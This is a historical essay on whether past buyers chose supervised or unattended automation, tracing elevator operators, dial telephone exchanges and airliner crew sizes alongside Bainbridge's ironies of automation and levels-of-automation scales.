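# Whether Past Markets Chose Supervised or Fully Autonomous Automation

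## What counts as a market choosing supervised or unsupervised automation

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation, defined it in 1991 as "a process that controls a function or task without human intervention", and Gawron (2019) reports in *Automation in Aviation* that other researchers have widely accepted this definition. Under a strict reading, a person has nothing to do once the machine is running. But owners of automatic machines have often kept paying someone to watch them, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a law or contract required it. The historical question is whether buyers kept that person when they were free not to. It matters now because people cite earlier machines as evidence on whether customers will favour AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that they can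 control.

### Watching and limits

A machine can have a person watching it, fixed limits, both or neither. "Bounded" and "autonomous" are therefore not opposites, and the question should not be framed as a choice between them.

In supervised automation, the machine acts by itself while an assigned person watches and can take over. In unsupervised automation, which most sources call "fully autonomous", the machine runs in ordinary service with nobody assigned to watch it. Bounded automation stays within fixed limits of place, task, amount or time, with or without a supervisor.

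| | Fixed limits | No fixed limits on task or place |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches | A fairground carousel that runs a set cycle, with an attendant at the stop button | A car that steers and brakes by itself on any road, with the driver watching |
| Nobody watches | A washing machine that runs a set cycle while its owner is at work | An AI agent left overnight with its owner's email and bank card, free to take on any errand that comes up |

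The washing machine is hard to classify in the usual terms because it is both autonomous and tightly bounded. It runs without anyone watching it, but it does only one job, in one place, for an hour or two. Its sales could therefore be counted as evidence that households prefer autonomous machines or that they prefer bounded ones.

The owner can go to work partly because the door stays locked while the drum turns. This lock is a hard limit, meaning that the equipment enforces it without a person having to notice or act. A sticker warning people not to open the door would be a soft limit. The carousel's stop button is a kill switch, a control that stops a whole system at once. Kill switches can also be automatic, in which case they need no attendant.

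The AI agent in the last cell is an example of open-ended automation, which is unsupervised and has no fixed limits on its task or place. Buyers can reject open-ended automation and still choose a machine that runs without a supervisor, such as a washing machine. So a finding that buyers kept limits on the task or place does not show that they also kept a human supervisor.

### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

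*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) contains the best-known scale of how far a machine acts without a person. It has ten levels, from human control at the bottom to computer control at the top. The paper reviewed how people and computers could divide control of remote undersea vehicles fitted with mechanical arms and sensors.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the scale in 2000, and Gawron reproduces their version. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and acts, ignoring the person. The 1978 wording of level 1 was a little different. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer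 Configurations* (2019), the person does the whole job up to the point where the computer takes over to execute the decision. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. Level 8 is complete autonomy on the revised eight-level scale in PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a reference page for oil and gas engineers, but on the ten-level scale a computer at level 8 still informs the person if asked.

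Level 5 corresponds to step approval, in which the machine waits for a person's consent before each consequential action. The levels just above it look like supervised automation only if somebody is there. At level 7, for example, the computer acts and then always informs the person, but the definition doesn't specify whether an employer pays anyone to read the message.

For a study of what people bought, the larger gap is that the scale leaves out limits on place, task or amount. A program that pays invoices without asking anyone gets the same number whether it can pay up to 50 dollars or 50 million. The washing machine and the overnight AI agent both belong near the top, although the washing machine is unlikely to do anything worse than ruin some clothes and flood a kitchen.

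Thomas Sheridan would probably not have objected to this complaint. *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), which attacks the use of levels of automation for cars, quotes his 2018 remark that he never meant them as "a prescription for designing automation". Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, made a related point at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018). She said that her students hear "level five" and set out to design a level-five machine, although a single mission will run at several levels depending on the task and the phase of flight. Buyers, too, may automate one part of the work and not another. The carousel turns by itself, but somebody still straps the children in, so "the owner kept a human" means little without knowing which part of the work the human does.

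Several researchers have added a second axis, but seldom one for the limits on what a system may do. Gawron recounts that in 1987 Earl Wiener separated how much the computer monitors from how much it controls. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected that on a single line, more automation must mean less human control, and proposed two axes so that designers could aim for a high degree of both. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test of computer-using agents with 416 tasks in 15 applications, comes closest to an axis of limits. It sorts the tasks by level of automation and, separately, by "generalization scope". That scope measures how widely an agent's abilities carry over, whereas a limit depends on what the owner permits, so an agent able to do almost anything may have permission to do only one thing.

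### When a purchase counts as a choice

A purchase shows a buyer's preference only among the available options. Economists call inferring preferences from purchases "revealed preference", and the inference fails when the buyer had only one option. A purchase is a free choice between supervised and unsupervised automation when both versions were legal and on sale. A mandate, a limit, or a legal requirement for a human role takes that choice away from the buyer.

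The supervised share of all sales can differ greatly from the supervised share among buyers who had a choice. Suppose a manufacturer of automatic floor scrubbers sells 1,000 machines a year in Northland and 1,000 in Southland, and in each country 900 have an attendant's console and 100 do not. In Northland both models are legal everywhere, and 900 buyers decided that an attendant was worth the wage. In Southland the fire code requires an attendant in every large warehouse. 900 of the buyers there own large warehouses, and the other 100, who could have bought either model, all chose the one without a console. Supervised machines make up 90 percent of sales in both countries, but among buyers who had a choice, the share is 90 percent in Northland and zero in Southland.

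Distinguishing Northland from Southland requires evidence from outside the ledger. To check for a mandate, a researcher can start with the text of the rule in force where and when the sale took place, but that rule may not have been the reason the attendant stayed. Buyers' behavior before the rule and after its repeal is better evidence. If Southland's owners removed their attendants soon after the fire code changed, the code had been keeping them there. If the owners kept them for years, the code may only have required what owners were doing anyway.

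Even when supervised and unsupervised versions of a machine are both legal and on sale, a union contract can prevent the buyer from choosing between them. Legality and availability are therefore necessary for a market choice, but not sufficient. The sign of such a constraint is that staffing changes when the contract expires, or differs between union and non-union firms that run the same machine. Insurance removes the choice only in some cases. A firm that cannot operate without insurance has no choice if every insurer refuses to cover unattended machines. If insurers only charge more for the risk, the buyer still decides whether to pay.

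The absence of an unsupervised product is the hardest of these to interpret. Catalogues and approval records can show that nobody sold one in a given year, but they rarely show why. Engineers may not have known how to build one, or a manufacturer may have been able to build it but feared lawsuits or believed nobody would buy it. Only the last explanation is evidence about demand, and it is indirect because it relies on a seller's guess about customers.

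A purchase constrained by a mandate is evidence of what lawmakers wanted, or what they thought voters wanted, and one constrained by a staffing clause is evidence of what workers were able to bargain for. Only free choices are direct evidence of what buyers wanted, and even those depend on the prices at the time. An owner who drops the attendant saves a wage, and if the machine then injures a passer-by who has no way to claim compensation, the owner pays for none of the harm. Under a different liability rule, the same owner, with the same preferences, might hire the attendant back. The record should therefore include who paid for the human and who bore the harm, alongside the sales figures.

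### The weakness of supervision

Buyers who pay for a supervisor may be getting less than they think. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates every task he can and leaves the rest to the operator, who must then watch for faults and take over when one appears.

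People are bad at monitoring automation. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cited vigilance experiments published in 1950 which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm has failed. Keeping a written log does not help much, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When the computer decides faster than a person can, and on more variables, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since the plant may have installed the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough.

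Taking over fails partly because skills fade without use. An operator who used to run the plant by hand but has since only watched it may be a beginner again. An experienced operator brings the process to a new setting smoothly and in few moves, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An operator who has only been watching also lacks a picture of what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that picture, but someone answering an alarm doesn't have that time. By then something has already gone wrong, and the work calls for more skill than usual. This leads to the last of Bainbridge's ironies, which is that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person, may need the most spending on training.

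She also reported a worry that the supervisors of her day were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. If so, a supervised machine's early safety record will overstate how well supervision works later.

Later experiments partly support Bainbridge. In simulator work that Gawron summarises, Casner and Schooler (2014) found that 18 airline pilots reported more thoughts unrelated to the task when a flight went to plan (21 percent) than when it did not (7 percent). A companion study put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they used. Their instrument scan and hand-flying held up, but they were worse at navigating without the flight computer and at recognising failures. Bainbridge had expected manual skills to fade as well, though a sample of 16 pilots is weak evidence against her prediction.

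A buyer can reasonably keep a supervisor for reasons other than catching faults. Bainbridge noted that automating some part of the work may cost more than the product justifies, and that the public may refuse a high-risk system with no human in it. The supervisor may also be there to take the blame. Canellas and Haga compare the supervising driver to the member of a two-person team who never saw the instructions, must finish the job without notice if the partner cannot, and is entirely at fault if the team fails. A manufacturer might find such a person useful even if he never caught a fault. Sales figures don't show which of these reasons led a buyer to keep a supervisor.

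Bainbridge's remedies depended on how the machine could fail. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the equipment shut itself down without a human monitor. Where a failure runs its course in seconds, as in a pressurized-water nuclear reactor, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised because it cannot simply stop, and its failures are usually slower. She saw a use for a person in that case, given frequent practice in a good simulator.

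## Telephone exchanges and elevators, 1890s to 1970s

An elevator with a fault can usually stop where it is, and a caller whose call fails to connect can try again. Both machines are therefore close to the case in which Bainbridge would have let the equipment shut itself down without a human monitor. Yet most elevators and telephone exchanges kept their operators for decades after unattended versions appeared in the 1890s. Most of that delay came from the early machines' limitations. The wish to have a person in charge also contributed to the delay for elevators, though probably less than is usually claimed.

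### Push-button elevators in small buildings

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a two-part trade history by the architectural historian Lee Gray, traces elevators without operators to the 1890s. They appeared first in private houses and then in small apartment buildings.

Passengers had to do much of the work in these cars. Gray counts eight steps: press a button to call the car, open the shaft and car doors, step in, close the doors, press the button for a floor, open the doors on arrival, step out, and close the doors again. The car travelled to the chosen floor automatically and stopped roughly level with the landing if it moved slowly. It answered only one call at a time, so anyone else had to wait until it was free, which was tolerable in a house with six flats but not in an office building during the morning rush.

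Some busier buildings bought "dual control" cars, which could switch between an operator's lever and push buttons. An operator ran the car during the morning, noon and evening rush hours, and passengers ran it themselves the rest of the day, so the owner needed only one part-time operator. Owners paid for an operator only in the hours when one moved more people than self-service did. If their main worry had been nervous passengers, they would have had little reason to let passengers run the car alone after the rush.

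### Collective control

In 1925 three engineers at the Otis elevator company, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on three more automatic systems. Two of them still had an operator. In the design they filed in February, the car found its own stops, but the operator pressed the floor buttons for passengers and worked the doors. The car did not leave a floor until the operator moved a lever, which amounted to approving each step. In the department-store version, the car stopped at every floor automatically, which left the operator time to announce the merchandise. The third system, filed on May 21, had no operator.

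The operatorless system became known as collective control, because the car collected everyone going in its direction. Each landing had an "up" and a "down" button, and the controller stored the calls. If a passenger started down from the eighth floor while people on the fifth and third floors were waiting to go down, the car stopped at five, then at three, then at the ground floor. An older push-button car would have made three separate trips. At the end of its run the car reversed automatically, and when no calls were left it parked at a floor the owner had chosen, which might be the top floor in the morning and the ground floor in the evening. If somebody called the car and walked away, it waited a few seconds and moved on. In a building with several cars, only one answered each call, and the others started only as calls accumulated.

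Otis promoted automatic elevators to building owners largely as a way to save on wages. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told the national association of building owners and managers that two elevators in 24-hour service would generally need four operators, costing about $4,000 a year in total. An architectural magazine had also written in 1926 that an automatic elevator "never loafs in the hallways". Gray quotes both but doesn't give the price of the equipment, so we can't tell how quickly the savings would have paid for it.

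Passengers in these new cars still had to go through all eight steps. Power-operated doors were available by the mid-1920s, but Otis fitted them only to cars with operators. In those cars, the doors began to open a few inches before the landing, and the operator closed them with a lever once everybody was in. Gray found no explanation from the time for this restriction, but he guesses that power doors were still too crude to be safe without an operator. If he is right, a large part of the operator's job in an office elevator around 1930 was to check that nobody was in the doorway.

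A busy building needed two things to do without elevator operators: power doors that would not crush a passenger, and group control, in which a single controller spaces out a bank of elevators and divides the calls among them. Previously, an employee called a starter did this from the lobby by signalling to each operator when to leave. The 1925 patents already included a simple form of group control, a rule that only one car answers each call. By 1953 owners were installing fully automatic elevators in office buildings, and manufacturers named Chicago as the leading city, according to a newspaper clipping in Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*.

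For about half a century, owners of small buildings could choose between attended and unattended elevators, but owners of large buildings had little real choice. An office landlord who hired operators in 1930 had no machine available that could do the same work.

### The limits that replaced the operator

An elevator without an operator is unsupervised, but its movement is tightly limited. The shaft confines it to one vertical line, much as a guideway later confined driverless trains. In the Otis designs, switches at the top and bottom of the shaft reversed the car whatever the passenger did.

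Door interlocks, a hard limit that keeps the car from moving while a door is open, took over more of the operator's safety work. The February 1925 design had an emergency switch behind a glass cover that let the car run with its doors open during a fire, so it could not run that way in ordinary service. The operatorless design also had a switch under the floor that responded to a passenger's weight and closed the shaft door after the passenger left. Automatic leveling, which Otis had developed for fast elevators, removed the step between the car and the landing that an operator would otherwise have had to judge by eye. Passengers still had a safety switch that cut the power and applied the brakes.

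The interlock was better than the operator it replaced at preventing at least one kind of accident. Gray described it to NPR, the American public radio network. A businessman sees the car leaving, jumps for it, trips and lies half in and half out, and the operator has no time to stop. With an interlock, the car cannot start until the doors have closed, so avoiding this accident does not depend on an operator's reactions. But Gray's articles give no accident rates for attended and unattended cars, so they cannot show which was safer overall.

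### The 1945 strike

NPR broadcast that interview as part of the best-known version of the elevator story, Henn's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*. Henn reports that the driverless elevator arrived in 1900 and that people hated it, walking back out when they saw no operator. In 1945, a strike by New York's elevator operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry tried to reassure the public with advertisements showing children and grandmothers pressing the buttons, a soothing recorded voice, and a red stop button. Henn compared the driverless elevator to Google's self-driving car.

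Some of this is probably true, since Gray himself is Henn's source for the passengers who walked out, and a manufacturer would have little reason to pay for reassuring advertisements if passengers were not nervous. But Gray's trade history does not fit the claim that passengers refused driverless elevators until the strike. People had been riding in them at home since the 1890s. Otis was advertising collective control "without Elevator Operator" in 1927, eighteen years before the strike, and it had a technical reason for not automating elevators in large buildings.

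Events after the strike also fit the story poorly. New York still had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and had 10,000 by late 1963, according to Thomas Shortman, the president of a building workers' union, in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was only then about to start converting its elevators, eighteen years after the strike. Chicago, not New York, led in automatic office elevators in 1953. The strike may well have made New York landlords more eager to replace their operators, but we would expect a slow decline if owners replaced elevators as the equipment improved and wages rose.

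The Empire State Building's figures support the wage explanation. It employed 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its management planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic ones, dismiss 65 operators, and recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year for each operator. Otis's figure in 1927 was about $1,000. Inflation explains part of the difference, but an owner in 1963 had a much stronger reason to automate than one in 1927.

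The 1963 report describes a fear of other passengers, which no interlock could have relieved. Some young women refused to board an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were in it. No police figures were available to show that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular, but some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars, with screens in the lobby for the doorman. The owners of these buildings had removed the elevator operator and then assigned another employee to watch the passengers.

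The Chicago operators' union made the same argument in 1953. Martin Dwyer, whose Local 65 represented 4,000 operators and starters, told tenants that attended elevators would have prevented assaults, robberies and murders in apartment houses, and that automatic ones would not lower their rent. He had jobs to protect, so his claims about crime are weak evidence. His appeal to tenants is more informative, because a union backed by a law or a firm staffing clause would have had less need to make it.

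Gray's history and the 1953 and 1963 reports mention no law requiring an operator. Some cities may still have had one, most likely in a local building code, but a trade historian would probably have mentioned such laws if they had been holding back the market generally. A few operators still remain. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes protests after New York's transit authority announced plans to reassign two dozen of them from five of its deepest subway stations.

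### The first dial exchanges

In a manual telephone exchange, an operator answered the caller, asked for a name or number, and plugged a wire into the right socket. With full dial service, the caller dialed the number and the machine made the connection, so no operator took part in an ordinary local call.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic switch in 1889. In its later form, each turn of a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to connect the caller to the number dialled. The routing was fixed, so a mistake by the caller or the machine would usually cause nothing worse than a wrong number. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, recounts that the first commercial installation opened in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892, and that Strowger offered his system to the Bell companies, which did not reply.

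The Bell companies' managers had reasons to keep using operators. An operator knew her 50 to 100 assigned customers by name. If someone didn't answer, she tried to find him around town, and if that failed she took a message. She gave the time and the weather, made wake-up calls, and sent for the police or a doctor when a subscriber picked up the handset in an emergency. A dial made the customer do part of the work. Exchanges that switched to dial had to make new arrangements for emergency calls, and they kept some operators.

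Independent companies that entered the business after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired in 1894 bought the early automatic exchanges, mostly for small towns and rural areas. It was hard to justify paying a night operator at a village exchange that handled only a few calls after dark. The independents promoted dial service as private, cheap and free of operators' mistakes, while the Bell companies promoted their operators.

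The competition between Bell and the independent telephone companies is weak evidence of whether subscribers preferred operators or automatic service. The independents had about half the market by 1907, but only some 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service in 1910, so most independent customers still relied on operators. Bell then defeated or bought many of its rivals, largely through its control of long-distance lines, so subscribers may have chosen Bell for its operators or just to call other cities.

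### Why AT&T took so long

AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and converted its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) ask why a company with plenty of capital and its own equipment factory took nearly 90 years after the invention of the automatic switch to finish converting its exchanges.

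Their answer for the first 30 of those years is partly that the machines were not good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s neither saved money nor improved service. The rest of their answer is that almost everything else in the business depended on the operator, who timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Callers asked for an exchange by name, which a dial with ten digits could not handle until AT&T put letters beside the numbers. Dial service also required new handsets, directories, buildings and accounting methods, and the public had to learn to dial.

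Feigenbaum and Gross turn this into a model. A firm carries out several activities, and each one combines a task of its own (billing, say) with a task that all of them share, which here is call switching. The unit cost of activity *i* is

g(i) = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β·1(γ₀ = γᵢ)

where γ₀ is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if it has not, and γᵢ does the same for the activity's own task. Automating either task saves ½α. The last term is an extra saving of β when both tasks use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. With everything manual the cost is 1 − β. Automating the switching alone brings it to 1 − ½α, which is an improvement only if ½α is greater than β. Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. The manual firm's cost is 0.80, replacing only the operators raises it to 0.85, and automating everything cuts it to 0.50. But full automation means paying the fixed cost of new equipment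 for every task, so a sensible firm may do nothing for a long time and then change a great deal at once.

They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of local "cutovers" to dial and added AT&T's list for large cities. They found 688 cities with a cutover by April 1940 and matched them to individual census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had a cutover in the period. Cities of that size usually switched all at once. Using difference-in-differences, they compare the change in a city's telephone workforce after its cutover with the change over the same years in cities without one, allowing for differences in population and for trends within each state.

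Cutovers reduced the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 percent, while the companies hired more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers. Feigenbaum and Gross read this as a reorganization of the whole business. This pattern is consistent with their model, but a company that replaces operators with machinery would hire mechanics under almost any theory, and nobody has measured β. The company's internal records, which list many things that had to change, are better evidence of interdependence.

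### Big cities first

After AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, it took nearly 60 more years to convert them all. Feigenbaum and Gross point to market size to explain the delay. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 telephones has about half a million. A city with 100 times as many telephones has about five billion, or 10,000 times as many connections. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, automation saves far more in the city.

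The order of adoption fits this explanation. By 1940 AT&T had at least partly converted 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Cities with twice the population were 12.5 percent more likely to have a cutover before 1940. But the squared cost is an assumption. Operators handled only the calls people made, not every possible call, and ordinary fixed costs would also have put big cities first. Either way, automatic switching paid only in larger markets until the equipment improved or the towns grew, and Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it converted.

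This seems to contradict the earlier pattern, in which small rural companies automated first. Price quotes the communications scholar Milton Mueller, who explains that early automatic systems also cost more per customer as the network grew, which favored small firms. Both accounts can be true if the machines of the 1890s handled large networks badly and those of the 1920s handled them better than operators could. The companies also had different reasons to automate, since the village companies wanted service at night and AT&T wanted to relieve overloaded switchboards.

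The accounts differ more on wages. Price argues that AT&T changed its mind probably mainly because operators' pay rose during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross find that cities where more young women already had jobs did not automate sooner, which counts against a labor shortage as the cause. But they compare cities with one another, and a nationwide wage rise could have led AT&T to automate around 1919 without affecting which city went first.

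AT&T was also a regulated monopoly for most of this period, so customers who disliked dialling could seldom go elsewhere. Regulation limited AT&T's return on its capital, which might have weakened its interest in cutting costs. But it also let the company cite new equipment as grounds for higher rates, and newspapers reported rate increases alongside many cutovers. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that monopoly explains the delay, because state-run systems abroad were just as slow. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia made the same transition between 1912 and 1991.

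AT&T had compared operators and machines for years on speed, accuracy and cost, and when the machines did better in big cities, it told its subsidiaries to buy them. Its choice is therefore good evidence of a telephone company's costs, but not of whether its customers wanted a human on the line.

### What happened to the operators

Dial service saved AT&T wages, but much of the loss fell on the women already working at the switchboards. In a separate study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) followed individual women from one census to the next, using family-tree records to trace those who had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched to dial were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Younger women who entered the labor market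 afterwards did not have lower employment, because secretarial and restaurant jobs grew.

The national total did not show this for a long time. According to Price, the number of operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 at mid-century, even as dial service spread, because people made more calls and still needed help with the complicated ones. The number fell below 250,000 by 1960 and to 40,000 by 1984. In 1964, the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the decline might be nearly over, because she expected no machine in the foreseeable future to handle the variety of calls that operators did.

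The number of elevator operators fell further, and they have become a standard example in arguments about automation and jobs. The economist James Bessen compared the detailed occupations in the 1950 US census with those that remained in 2010. Quartz reports that he found automation had eliminated only one of 270, the elevator operator. Charter's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* gives the total as 271. Another 32 occupations, such as boardinghouse keepers, disappeared for lack of demand, and five, including telegraph operators, because of technological obsolescence, according to Fox News' *Machines Have Only Completely Stolen One US Occupation Since 1950*.

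Bessen argues that machines usually take over only part of a job. Automating all of a job must reduce employment in it, but automating part may make the product so much cheaper that firms hire more people to meet demand, as happened with weavers during the Industrial Revolution. His count is good evidence that complete automation of an occupation was rare between 1950 and 2010.

Bessen's count is much weaker evidence that employers seldom removed people from the tasks that machines could do. It treats telephone operator as a surviving occupation, although American telecommunications companies employed only 1,460 operators by 2019. An occupation stays in the count as long as somebody still does it, even if almost every customer now uses the machine alone. The count also doesn't distinguish employers who kept a person because they wanted one from those who had no machine to buy or were obeying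 a law.

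## Airliner crews from the first autopilots to the two-pilot cockpit, 1914 to 1981

Around 1950 a long-distance airliner could carry two pilots, a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer. By the mid-1980s a new one usually needed only the two pilots. Elevator owners could do without an operator, but no manufacturer offered airlines a passenger aircraft that flew with nobody in the cockpit. Airlines, unions and regulators instead argued about how many people should monitor the aircraft.

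### What an early autopilot did

In June 1914, at a safety competition near Paris, Lawrence Sperry flew a Curtiss flying boat past the judges with his hands off the controls while his mechanic walked out along a wing. A gyroscopic stabiliser kept the aircraft level.

A gyroscope's heavy, fast-spinning wheel keeps its axis pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around it. The Sperry autopilots of the 1930s had one gyroscope for attitude (how far the aircraft had pitched or rolled) and another for heading. When a gust dropped the left wing, the angle between the airframe and the attitude gyroscope changed. That opened a valve, and a hydraulic piston moved the ailerons until the wings were level again. The autopilot corrected pitch with the elevators and heading with the rudder in the same way.

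The pilot still had plenty to do. The heading gyroscope drifted, so he had to reset it against the compass about every 15 minutes. The autopilot also did not correct for being blown sideways, so an aircraft that kept its heading perfectly for an hour in a 20-mile-an-hour crosswind would end up about 20 miles to one side. The pilot navigated, set the throttles, watched the engines and the weather, and took off and landed by hand.

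### Automatic landing

Fog gave British airlines a reason to automate landings too. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight, although regulators took several more years to allow such landings in dense fog.

The aircraft followed the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams transmitted from the runway. One beam showed whether the aircraft was left or right of the centreline, and the other whether it was above or below the descent path. The autopilot steered to correct both errors. Close to the ground the descent beam was no longer accurate enough, so a radio altimeter measured the height while the autopilot raised the nose and the throttles closed for touchdown.

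A fault in the last few seconds of a landing in fog leaves the pilot almost no time to take over, and he may not be able to see the runway. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to failures this fast. With a single control channel, a fault could fly the aircraft into the ground. With two, the equipment could detect a disagreement and disconnect, but it could not identify the faulty channel. The Trident had three, so the two that agreed could override a faulty one and finish the landing.

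British regulators wanted automatic landing to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. If each channel had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing during the final seconds, a single channel would miss that target by a factor of 100. With three independent channels, the chance of at least two failing would be about 3 in 10 billion.

That calculation doesn't cover a fault that affects all three channels at once, such as a bent radio beam. Airports therefore needed monitored transmitters, standby power, and rules to keep vehicles and taxiing aircraft from distorting the signal. Automatic landing worked only at runways with this equipment, and many lacked it. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) still recommended better landing beams so that airports would keep pace with the aircraft.

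### The navigator, the radio operator and the flight engineer

Equipment replaced the navigator and the radio operator without a comparable public fight in the United States. The radio operator sent and received Morse code over long distances, and the job disappeared when voice radio became clear enough for pilots to use. The navigator fixed the aircraft's position over oceans by sighting stars and calculating from speed, heading and wind. Radio position-fixing reduced that work, and from about 1970 inertial navigation took over the rest. An inertial system measures the aircraft's accelerations and uses them to calculate its speed and then its distance from a known starting point.

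The flight engineer was harder to remove. He managed the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. On some early flights he was also a mechanic, a practice McLucas and colleagues date to 1933, when Pan American began to carry one on some aircraft for repairs in flight or at outlying stations. By 1947 U.S. airlines were arguing that no domestic route needed a flight engineer.

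Several domestic airlines had already acted on that view. After the Second World War, they converted military transports that had flown with an engineer into airliners with a crew of two. The Douglas DC-6 entered service in 1947 with a two-person cockpit, and Boeing was developing its 377 for a crew of two or three, depending on the customer's preference. But the Boeing 307 had entered service in 1940 with three people in the cockpit, although its certificate required only two, and Lockheed had designed the Constellation with a seat for an engineer.

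### The 80,000-pound rule

A series of accidents to four-engine airliners led President Truman to set up a board of inquiry in June 1947. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which wrote the safety rules at the time, held hearings that October. The pilots' and flight engineers' representatives wanted a third crew member. The airlines' trade association and the manufacturers other than Lockheed did not. Among the airlines, only Eastern and TWA, which had committed themselves to the Constellation, favoured one.

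In 1948 the CAB required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. It thought these aircraft had so many things needing attention that a pilot might not keep up, even with automatic devices on board (quoted in Cole, Wallen and Whiting, *Report to the President by the Emergency Board*, 1958). It also thought an engineer would reduce fatigue and take over mechanical duties while the pilots were flying on instruments or following complicated traffic instructions.

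The rule did not settle who should sit in the third seat. Cole and colleagues investigated a dispute at Eastern Air Lines, where 109 of 192 aircraft were four-engine types above the limit. The Flight Engineers' International Association (FEIA) wanted everyone in the seat to hold a mechanic's licence. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted a qualified pilot there, especially on the coming jets, which it expected to need less mechanical attention in flight. Eastern was officially neutral but offered evidence that its mechanics had not produced better results than all-pilot crews. The FEIA also asked Eastern to promise by contract to keep the engineer even if the CAB dropped its rule.

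The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by then responsible for safety, dropped the weight rule in April 1965. For aircraft certified after January 1, 1964, it would instead judge whether the proposed crew could handle the workload. The same year it certified the Douglas DC-9 and approved the British BAC-111, both with two pilots and no flight engineer. Most domestic airlines had opposed the engineer before the rule took effect, and several bought aircraft without one soon after it ended, so the rule was probably why those airlines had kept engineers.

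### The 737 with two pilots and with three

The Boeing 737 shows how a contract could require a third crew member when the law did not. The FAA certified the aircraft for two pilots in 1967, so every American airline could legally fly it with two. Freeze recalls in *Aviation's Safeguard*, an article in ALPA's magazine, that Boeing required three, partly because of ALPA's policy. The official chronology in McLucas and colleagues contradicts this and traces the third person to labour disputes at particular airlines.

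United's pilots wanted a crew of three on the 737. Federal arbitrators found that a crew of two should eventually be possible but that a third member would add to safety while the aircraft was new. In 1970 a panel required three for the length of the next union contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier then accepted three as well. In 1971 an arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two because it flew in fair weather and light traffic, but endorsed three for other 737s in the United States.

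Airlines began dropping the third pilot from the 737 within a few years. Frontier's pilots accepted a contract without one in 1976. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and a presidential emergency board ended the strike in 1979 by getting both sides to accept the smaller crew. Only United and Western still flew the 737 with three. United continued until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Crew size on the same aircraft had varied with the contract and the arbitrator, so a count of three-person 737 crews in the 1970s would be weak evidence of what the airlines wanted.

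### The 1981 Task Force

In August 1980 the FAA certified a longer DC-9, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. ALPA objected strongly, and Boeing's 757 and 767 were next in line for certification. The FAA had neither an administrator nor a deputy, so in March 1981 President Reagan asked three people to determine within 120 days whether two pilots were enough. John McLucas, the chairman, had run the FAA and the Air Force. Fred Drinkwater headed aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general.

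ALPA and the FEIA argued for three-person crews, while the manufacturers, the airlines and some other pilots' groups argued for two. The American Airlines pilots' union took a position in between, saying the question was whether two people could do the job in their cockpit as well as a larger crew. McLucas and colleagues thought it a mistake to treat one side as caring only about jobs or the other only about profit. They reasoned that both sides needed the airline to survive, and that either unnecessary wages or an accident could ruin it.

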